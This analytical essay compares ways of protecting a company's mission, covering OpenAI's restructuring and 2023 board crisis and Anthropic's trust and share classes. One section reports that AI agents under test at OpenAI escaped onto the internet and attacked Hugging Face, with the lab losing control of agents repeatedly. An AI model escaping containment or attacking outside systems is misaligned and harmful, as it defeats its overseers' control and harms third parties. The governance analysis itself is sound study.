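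One case is enough to show that guardians can overreach, and founders who had worried only about weak guardians should take that seriously. We can't tell from one case how often it happens. Fried and Reiter find only two companies whose investors had no way to remove such guardians, and both had a crisis. Even if only half of all such arrangements eventually broke down, there would be a one in four chance that both of these did.

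Their count also covers only companies whose mission sharply conflicted with investors' interests from the start. It leaves out the trustees who guarded Reuters' independence, and the independent directors who were supposed to protect the editors of *The Times* of London after Rupert Murdoch bought it. Van den Hoek cites a report that Murdoch could often sidestep those directors. Adding such cases would make the record more varied, since it would then include some guardians who did too little.

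### Seats on the board and promises on paper

Van den Hoek, discussing the same company, worries more about the owner's power than the guardians'. She ranks ways of protecting a mission by how well they last. Keeping ownership in a few hands and restricting the sale of shares ranks first, followed by formal control over board seats. Capped profits, mission statements in a charter and general vetoes rank lower, and promises about how the buyer will behave after a merger rank last. She reasons that whoever holds a seat can respond to disputes that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract.

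Until 2025 the record supported her. Unilever bypassed the board on the Israeli business, but it kept electing the successors the independent directors chose, even while those directors were suing it. She expected the board's control of its own seats to survive the spin-off, but within a year every independent director had gone. The claims that survived in court were about promised payments, which a judge can easily verify. The court has only allowed those claims to proceed, not upheld them, and the former directors may yet win back their seats.

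Magnum changed the rules on who could be a director, so it didn't need to outvote the directors. At Tarn, a charter that let the charity choose the panel would therefore not be enough if the board could set the panel's term limits or code of conduct. Those rules need to be as hard to amend as the right to appoint the panel, and by the same procedure. A nine-year limit is sensible in itself and could have kept the original board from becoming entrenched. But when an owner introduces it during a lawsuit and counts time already served, outsiders have good reason to suspect the owner's motive.

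Even while the independent directors held their seats, they lacked the power to carry out their decision. They could announce the end of a licence, which was enough to cause a crisis, but Unilever controlled the staff and could still make a deal with Zinger. Founders can reduce this risk by giving guardians a few decisions that they can carry out in full. Tarn's panel, for example, can halt a training run. If it could only declare publicly that the run should stop, it would be in a similar position to Ben & Jerry's board.

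### When a foundation owns the company

Many other companies have owners with a mission and no history of public war with investors. Fried and Reiter compare four of them.

| Company | Who votes | Who profits | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey (chocolate) | A charitable trust has about 80% of the votes | The trust, which supports a school, and other shareholders | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | A foundation appoints most of the directors | The foundation, which funds research and other causes, and other shareholders | Yes |
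| Bosch (engineering) | A separate trust has 93% of the votes and the founder's descendants 7% | Mainly a charitable foundation with about 94% of the shares | No |
| Patagonia (outdoor clothing) | A purpose trust has all the votes | A nonprofit that holds all the other shares | No |

At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the owner needs profits to fund its charitable work. A more profitable Hershey can support more pupils, so the trustees and the outside shareholders mostly want the same thing. Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors who could object if they sacrificed profit, but they also can't raise large sums by selling shares to outsiders.

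Conflict at these companies is milder, though it does occur. In 2002 Hershey's trustees explored a sale, which would have spread the school's money over more investments. Employees, local people and Pennsylvania's attorney general objected, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later argued from share-price movements that blocking the sale had cost the trust and the other shareholders a great deal. In 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors left after disagreeing with the foundation about how quickly to renew the board. That dispute was about running the business, and nobody accused the foundation of sacrificing profit to its charitable aims.

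Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to study statistically. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that these companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. In an earlier study of the Copenhagen stock exchange, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies performed at least as well financially as other listed companies, which is surprising if companies need owners who personally want profit. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers.

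A founder, though, usually gives away a company that has already succeeded. Suppose 100 sturdy companies each have a 90% chance of lasting another twenty years and 100 fragile ones a 50% chance. Founders give 40 of the sturdy companies and 10 of the fragile ones to foundations, and ownership has no effect at all. The survival rates are then

foundation-owned: (40 × 90% + 10 × 50%)/50 = 82%

others: (60 × 90% + 90 × 50%)/150 = 66%

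Researchers can compare companies of similar size, age and industry, but they can't easily measure how much a founder cared about the company's future. Some of the longer survival is also almost automatic, because a company often disappears from the records when another company buys it, and a foundation that refuses to sell prevents that. The data are therefore good evidence that foundation ownership doesn't usually ruin a company, but weaker evidence that it makes one last.

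They provide even less evidence about whether a company would give up profit for its mission. If Tarn belonged to a foundation that funded hospitals, stopping the training of its best model would leave less money for the hospitals, and the trustees might feel obliged to let it continue. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, has funded scientific research since the nineteenth century, and this has never required the brewer to stop selling beer.

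## OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity and later created a business to pay for its research, whereas Carlsberg and Bosch were successful businesses before foundations came to own them.

### A purpose, a promise and a cap on profits

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its first certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain and committed it to seek to make its technology open source "when applicable". That qualifier allowed later managers to keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI has since changed its legal purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The shorter mission statement in its tax filings lost the word "safely" around the time of the 2025 restructuring (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Because the certificate sets the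 legal purpose, that edit mattered more to OpenAI's reputation than to its legal duties.

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that included an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. According to the Charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

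Although this promise includes a number, it is a standard, because OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed soon. The Charter gives nobody else the right to make that judgement, and OpenAI would make it when it had the most to lose. Another principle in the Charter requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge of AI, which gives a reluctant board a reason to keep competing.

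In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary under its control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It later said the cap was meant to remove its incentive to seek unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophic.

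Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and returns are capped at $1 billion. A cautious plan will return $50 million for certain, while a reckless plan has a 1% chance of returning $10 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The reckless plan is worth $100 million on average without the cap, twice as much as the cautious one, but only $10 million with it. But if the reckless plan offers an even chance of returning $200 million or nothing, it is worth $100 million with or without the cap. The cap discouraged bets on enormous winnings, but it did not reduce ordinary commercial pressure.

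### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though he had voted for the dismissal. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

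The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. But it could not stop the staff from leaving. Microsoft supplied the computers and had a licence to use OpenAI's models, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI in-house. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

Most of the staff opposed the directors who guarded the mission, even though they had joined a company controlled by a charity. Their letter appealed to the mission, accusing the directors of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The Charter gives that view some support, because it counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it. Most of the staff evidently didn't think the mission could require so much of them, or didn't believe that this was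 such a case.

Reputation also worked against the directors. They gave no examples of what Altman had concealed, so employees and business partners who trusted him had only one vague sentence as a reason to doubt him.

### What the participants have said about their motives

The directors' reasons are fairly well documented. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in October 2025 for a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from one colleague, and he acknowledged that some of what he had believed was second-hand. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

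Helen Toner, another of the four, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner's account and WilmerHale's conclusion conflict less than they seem to, because a board that can't rely on its chief executive's reports can't oversee safety, even if it has no concerns about a particular model.

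The staff's motives are mostly inferred, since the letter doesn't show how many would have signed if they had owned no shares.

Fried and Reiter see the episode as overreach. The directors gave Altman no chance to respond, warned none of the people whose cooperation they needed, and had no plan for keeping the staff. They also left the mission less protected, because the directors most willing to confront the chief executive lost their seats.

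*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead concludes that commercial interests defeated the guardians, in which case careful preparation might not have helped.

Both readings could be right, since the board's poor preparation made commercial resistance easier to organise. If the directors had published convincing evidence on the first day and the staff had still threatened to leave, that would have favoured the second reading. Sutskever's reversal doesn't settle the question, because he may have come to think the dismissal was a mistake, or still have thought it justified but not worth the company's collapse.

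### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI kept raising money, and by September 2024 it was planning to turn its business into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have kept shares and spent the proceeds on charitable work. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and her counterpart in California, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

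In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In early May the company dropped the most disputed part of its plan, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its later *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions".

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings is describing her own success there, but OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with both offices and with civic leaders when it announced the change. The attorneys general also had a strong bargaining position. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to invest $40 billion, half of which depended on a restructuring that removed the limit on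 investors' returns. A lawsuit could have delayed that money even if OpenAI eventually won.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI can now rent computers elsewhere, so Microsoft has somewhat less leverage than it had in 2023.

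### What binds the foundation and the company

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office sets out the state's terms. Its only parties are the attorney general and the foundation, so most of the terms bind the company that builds the models only through the company's charter and its contracts with the foundation.

| Commitment | What binds the company | How it can change |
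|---|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Special shares, called Class N, that the foundation holds | The foundation's board may give up the shares; it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control |
| The company has the same mission as the foundation | The company's charter | The foundation approves the change in writing and gives California 21 days' notice |
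| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The company's charter | By amending the charter; the memorandum doesn't name this duty among the changes that need the foundation's approval or 21 days' notice |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release | A contract between the company and the foundation | The foundation's board may change the committee's authority after telling California |
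| The company publishes the Charter and a yearly report on its progress | The foundation's control over the company | The memorandum has no procedure for changing the Charter |

California can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither party can end it alone, but a future attorney general and the foundation could agree to end it without anyone else's consent. Both attorneys general are elected, so the officials who negotiated these terms will eventually be replaced.

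Jennings obtained much the same commitments as a condition of not objecting, including advance notice of significant changes in governance. California requires the company to publish the Charter, while Delaware also requires it to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

California gets 21 days' notice of a change but can't veto it. If Bonta disliked a change, he would have to persuade the foundation to drop it or ask a court to stop it. The period starts only once he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense. Even so, three weeks is very little time to challenge the sale of one of the world's most valuable companies.

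The memorandum also describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. This wording leaves open whether other shareholders could remove a director they disliked, though the foundation would choose any replacement.

Much therefore depends on the foundation's directors, nearly all of whom are also directors of the company. The memorandum required the foundation to have two directors who do not sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the other in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, the remaining nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. Those nine could propose a change as directors of the company and approve it as directors of the foundation, outvoting the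 other two. They must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did try to impose their judgement in 2023, but their failure still supports his doubts, because the nonprofit had formal power then too.

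The new safety committee can stop a release, which is a narrower and perhaps more useful power. Staff can't reverse that decision by threatening to leave, although they could pressure the directors who appoint the committee.

### Why the purpose survived and its terms did not

Charity law made it hard for OpenAI's directors to discard its original purpose. A charity's assets must serve its purpose, and directors can't release assets the charity already holds from that purpose by amending its certificate of incorporation. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case were all of humanity. California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that hold assets in California. If OpenAI had simply given its investors control of the business, either attorney general could have sued.

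But the law protects the purpose and the value of the assets more than any one structure. The cap on profits was a means to that purpose, so OpenAI could argue that another arrangement would serve it equally well. Nobody had to show that the old purpose had become impossible to fulfil, which *cy-près* would have required. The attorneys general only had to decide that the new terms were acceptable.

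The new terms changed what the charity could gain. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* put the foundation's stake at about 26% of the company. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion of the company's value, with the rest going to the nonprofit:

| Final value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
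|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | Nothing | $0.21 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the new terms are worth more to the foundation if the company ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the old terms are worth more, and they were designed for the extreme success the founders worried about. The example leaves out later share issues and a warrant that gives the foundation more shares if the share price rises enormously. Under the new terms, the foundation also gains from every ordinary rise in the company's value, much as Hershey's trustees do, and loses money if a safety decision lowers that value.

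Humanity couldn't negotiate for itself, and the petitioners could only try to persuade the officials who negotiated on its behalf. Those officials also had other interests. Several of the memorandum's opening clauses concern jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists staying in the state among the concessions, alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. Bonta was bargaining for both safety and jobs, and OpenAI could offer one in place of the other, though this doesn't show that he accepted weaker safety terms in exchange for jobs.

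### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep it a charity and had enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring. OpenAI replied that his gifts came with no such promise and that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created great value for the nonprofit.

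On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. Musk said he only understood in 2023 how far OpenAI had changed, but the jury found that he knew enough by 2021. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke a promise.

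Time limits are a particular problem for anyone trying to stop gradual drift. The first steps may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the pattern is clear, the deadline for challenging them may have passed. Attorneys general have longer; California's has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes an appeal there in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

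### What remains of the Charter

The promise to assist a safer rival was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had begun to describe its principles differently. In April, Altman (2026) listed five in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than a commitment to stop competing with a rival, because OpenAI decides when such a period has come and what working together involves.

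OpenAI hasn't withdrawn its Charter promise to step aside, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that it would no longer do so. But in June OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the ones that guide its work, and Altman's post doesn't mention the Charter. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. Explaining whether the old promise still applies would have been a good way to start.

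The memorandum gives the promise a little legal support. It refers to the Charter "as published" on OpenAI's website and doesn't make clear whether the company must keep the wording of October 2025 or may publish a new version. Delaware's condition that the company use the Charter's principles is stronger, but a court would still have to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to success. So the promise depends mainly on whether OpenAI would lose anything by breaking it.

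### The attorneys general return

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Delaware also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

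On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and withheld details from investigators. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

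The lawsuit shows that an attorney general who approved the new structure was still willing to act against the company a year later. It is weaker evidence that the structure itself works. Bonta sued under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which he could also use against a company with no charitable purpose. The memorandum entitles his office to regular meetings and timely information, yet he says he had to use subpoenas and still didn't get the details he wanted.

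The attack also happened during testing, but the safety committee's most explicit power is to halt a release. The committee also oversees development and can require other safeguards, so it may have had the power to require a more secure test environment. Founders who write similar terms should state that the power to halt work covers training and testing as well as release.

### A stock market listing

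OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and expected a listing in 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). In November, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

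If the company lists its shares, new shareholders won't be able to elect its directors while the foundation keeps its Class N shares. The charter would also count against a shareholder who sued over the delay of a dangerous model, because it requires directors to ignore profit on safety questions. But a listing would make it easier for staff to sell their shares, and the share price would react to each delay within minutes of its announcement. Staff and investors could then put pressure on the board without having votes, as the people who overturned its decision did in 2023.

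## Anthropic's trust, founder control and stock market listing

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. Anthropic had set up a trust to protect its mission earlier that year, but the trustees could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, and a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule them.

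### A trust that gained power in stages

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds and which let it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors the trust could elect would grow as time passed and the company raised more money.

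Anthropic expected the trust to be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes the company's announcement on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, gave them that majority.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. At OpenAI, the mission guardians dismissed the chief executive themselves. Anthropic's extra step makes a rash dismissal less likely, but it also gives a chief executive more time to organise support. The trustees may also hear about a problem late, since directors see much more of the company than they do. However, the trustees receive safety briefings and can ask for outside reviews of the company's risk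 reports.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post about the company's share prospectus, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at choosing directors, but they are less able to tell for themselves whether a safety test has stopped measuring the danger.

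### The shareholders' failsafe

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers, lists three ways to amend the arrangement:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree
- the trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board
- a supermajority of stockholders decides without the trustees

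The time limit on agreements with the directors is sensible, because the trustees would otherwise be making agreements with people they had chosen. The stockholders' power to act without the trustees is a failsafe. The designers called the trust a "modest experiment", and investors needed a way out if it went badly. The required supermajority would grow over time, as people gained experience of the trust and more powerful technology required firmer commitment.

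That schedule fits much of the evidence from treaties and constitutions about making changes while little is at stake. But if the trustees and investors never disagree in the early years, the trust will become harder to change before anyone has learned how the trustees behave in a dispute.

Critics complained that Anthropic had not published the thresholds for shareholders to override the trustees. The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders therefore couldn't tell how easy an override would be. A secret threshold can still restrain investors, who know what it is, but it gives the public little reason to trust the company more.

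Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* later reported that, until November 2025, one way to rewrite the trust required 75% of the voting power. The alternative involved majorities of founders' and preferred shares. The 75% figure is a rough guide, because the page is machine-made and its own check rated the entry only partly correct. It also left out some non-voting shares. If 30 of every 100 shares had no vote, for example, holders of 53 could reach 75% of the rest and rewrite the trust.

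The right to enforce the trust raises a similar problem. According to the designers, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. A public-spirited investor could use this right against trustees who did nothing, but an investor who profited from their inaction wouldn't, and neither would the company's managers.

Fortune (2026) called the failsafe a "kill switch" and reported that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's but didn't think it had removed the underlying tension. The failsafe protects investors but weakens the guardians.

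The weakening can happen without a vote, for the same reason that the central banker in Lohmann's model gives way before politicians step in. Suppose investors would bother to overrule the trustees only over a decision that cost them more than $10 billion. Trustees who know this can support a delay costing $8 billion, but they will avoid one costing $30 billion even if safety requires it. An unused failsafe therefore does not prove that the trustees have acted freely.

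### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders a special class of shares, similar to one at the software company Palantir. Trading began on 19 November, after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. At that valuation, the shares on sale were about 5% of the company.

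Anthropic now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | A single share with 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no other votes | No |
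| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, based on a draft of the prospectus, reported that holders of Class F and Class A shares elect three directors and the trust elects four. The shareholders' first three directors are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and a director the company had yet to name. Because the founders have 50.1% of the votes, they decide all three elections. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

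Published accounts differ on how the trust fills one of its four seats, which thezvi describes as "trickier". In some, the trust elects that director as it does the other three, while in others it can only nominate someone, subject to a committee's consent. If a committee must consent, the trust freely chooses only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders. The seventh, who would have the deciding vote if the two sides split, would have to be acceptable to both.

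The founders' voting power greatly exceeds their financial stake. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. At the opening price of $111.50 that The Tech Portal reported, they were worth roughly $190 billion, a little under a tenth of the company. A majority of the seven founders decides the Class F vote, so four of them can direct it.

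This largely prevents amoral drift through a takeover, since a bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes. But the founders can still change their minds, and the public shareholders can't stop them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, relaying a CNBC report, notes that Anthropic said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies. Anthropic also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

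The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A Reuters report on the public filing, carried by KSL, names both members but describes no power to stop a release like the one OpenAI's committee has. According to the same report, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, and therefore exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its top executives, on its nominating committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of the company's owners, but it has also allowed an executive to help choose directors.

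### What happens when founders leave or the trust ends

Anthropic included terms for replacing parts of this structure, which it said would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The Class F share starts to expire once only two founders or their successors are left.

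That could take a long time. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, it would take a little over 20 years on average before only two remained. At 10% a year, it would take about half as long. Allowing successors could extend the period. But the founders left OpenAI around the same time, and a serious quarrel could make several of them leave Anthropic together.

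The founders' power also becomes more concentrated as members leave. Four of the seven members must agree on how to cast the vote, but if only three remain, two are enough. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, the two of them could cast 50.1% of the general votes.

A dismissed chief executive might keep some of this power. The terms mention removal for cause, which suggests that a founder the board dismissed without cause could remain in Founder LLC. The other founders could also keep re-electing him as a director. Altman had no comparable votes when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

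When the founders' Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. With seven directors, a shareholder who won every contested seat would normally need two annual elections to replace four of them. The trust would still elect a majority, so it would have more influence than it did while the founders held the share. thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

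Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending or passing to somebody who isn't bound by the mission. KSL reports that after such a transfer, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. However, directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance that purpose against other interests. The company would keep its stated mission, but nobody outside it would choose directors for their commitment to that mission.

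If ordinary amendments to Anthropic's charter count as general matters, the founders can block any of them. To pass one, they also need the board to propose it, so a fourth director must vote with their three. The disputed seat also matters because its occupant could supply that vote.

The founders may not always need that director. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In September, stol.it's German-language report *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* had said that employees would get special shares giving them a deciding vote on certain questions.

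It is unclear whether the older failsafe, which relied on a supermajority of investors, survived the listing. Accounts of it date from before the founders received their 50.1%, and the new override may have replaced it or been added to it. The answer affects Fried and Reiter's assessment, because they preferred Anthropic's structure partly for the protection it gave investors. If founders and employees now hold the override instead, they can still check the trustees, but outside investors have lost that protection.

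It would also mean that the people the trust is supposed to restrain could remove the restraint by agreeing among themselves. Requiring both groups to agree helps only if they sometimes disagree. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 90% of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board responsible for its mission.

How Anthropic distributes employees' votes may reduce this risk. According to thezvi, Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 800 of their 1,000 shares would get far more votes than a colleague who has pledged none, but would gain personally from only 200 shares. The votes therefore go mostly to people who have given up some of their own gain, although the charities they support still benefit from a high share price.

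### Pledged wealth and a fast-growing staff

The founders made a similar pledge in the prospectus, committing 80% of their personal Anthropic shares to charitable causes. At the opening price, that would have left each of them with about $5.4 billion. A safety decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost each founder around $540 million personally and their charities about $15 billion in total. The pledge makes greed a less likely reason to put profit first, but it gives founders who care about their charities an unselfish reason to protect the share price, as the trustees who own Hershey have.

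elDiarioAR's *Los “millonarios de papel” de la IA* reports that Anthropic's employees held share options worth about $119 billion at the end of September, an average of more than $20 million for each of roughly 5,300 people. The distribution is very uneven, but the research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 employees already owned at least $1 million in shares. On the first day of trading, employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their shares. They can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026, and the rest in stages over 180 days.

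During those months, a decision to stop a profitable model would reduce the value of shares that staff can't yet sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that this kind of stake could turn employees against a mission. Once staff can sell freely, they will have less to lose by objecting, but they will also be rich enough to leave. It may therefore be particularly hard for the trust to oppose management in the first year after the listing.

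Rapid hiring may also have changed the culture. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than 80% of the staff in September 2026 had joined since then. Many probably chose Anthropic for its reputation for safety, but others may have come for the shares. Nobody has published figures on how many would object if the company dropped a promise. Anthropic told investors that its culture is "low-ego, truth-seeking", but this is weak evidence because it comes from a document written to sell shares.

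Anthropic also cited its decision not to build some products, such as image and video generators, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The company gave up some revenue by doing this, but it also freed computing power for its main products, so the decision doesn't clearly show that it put safety above profit.

### What critics and investors made of its promises

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". According to Mint, the signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win the trust of investors, staff and the public while stepping back from earlier commitments. They included people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. One was Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, though the critics objected to choices made by Anthropic's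 own leaders.

One of those choices came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed from its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The trust did not publicly prevent this change.

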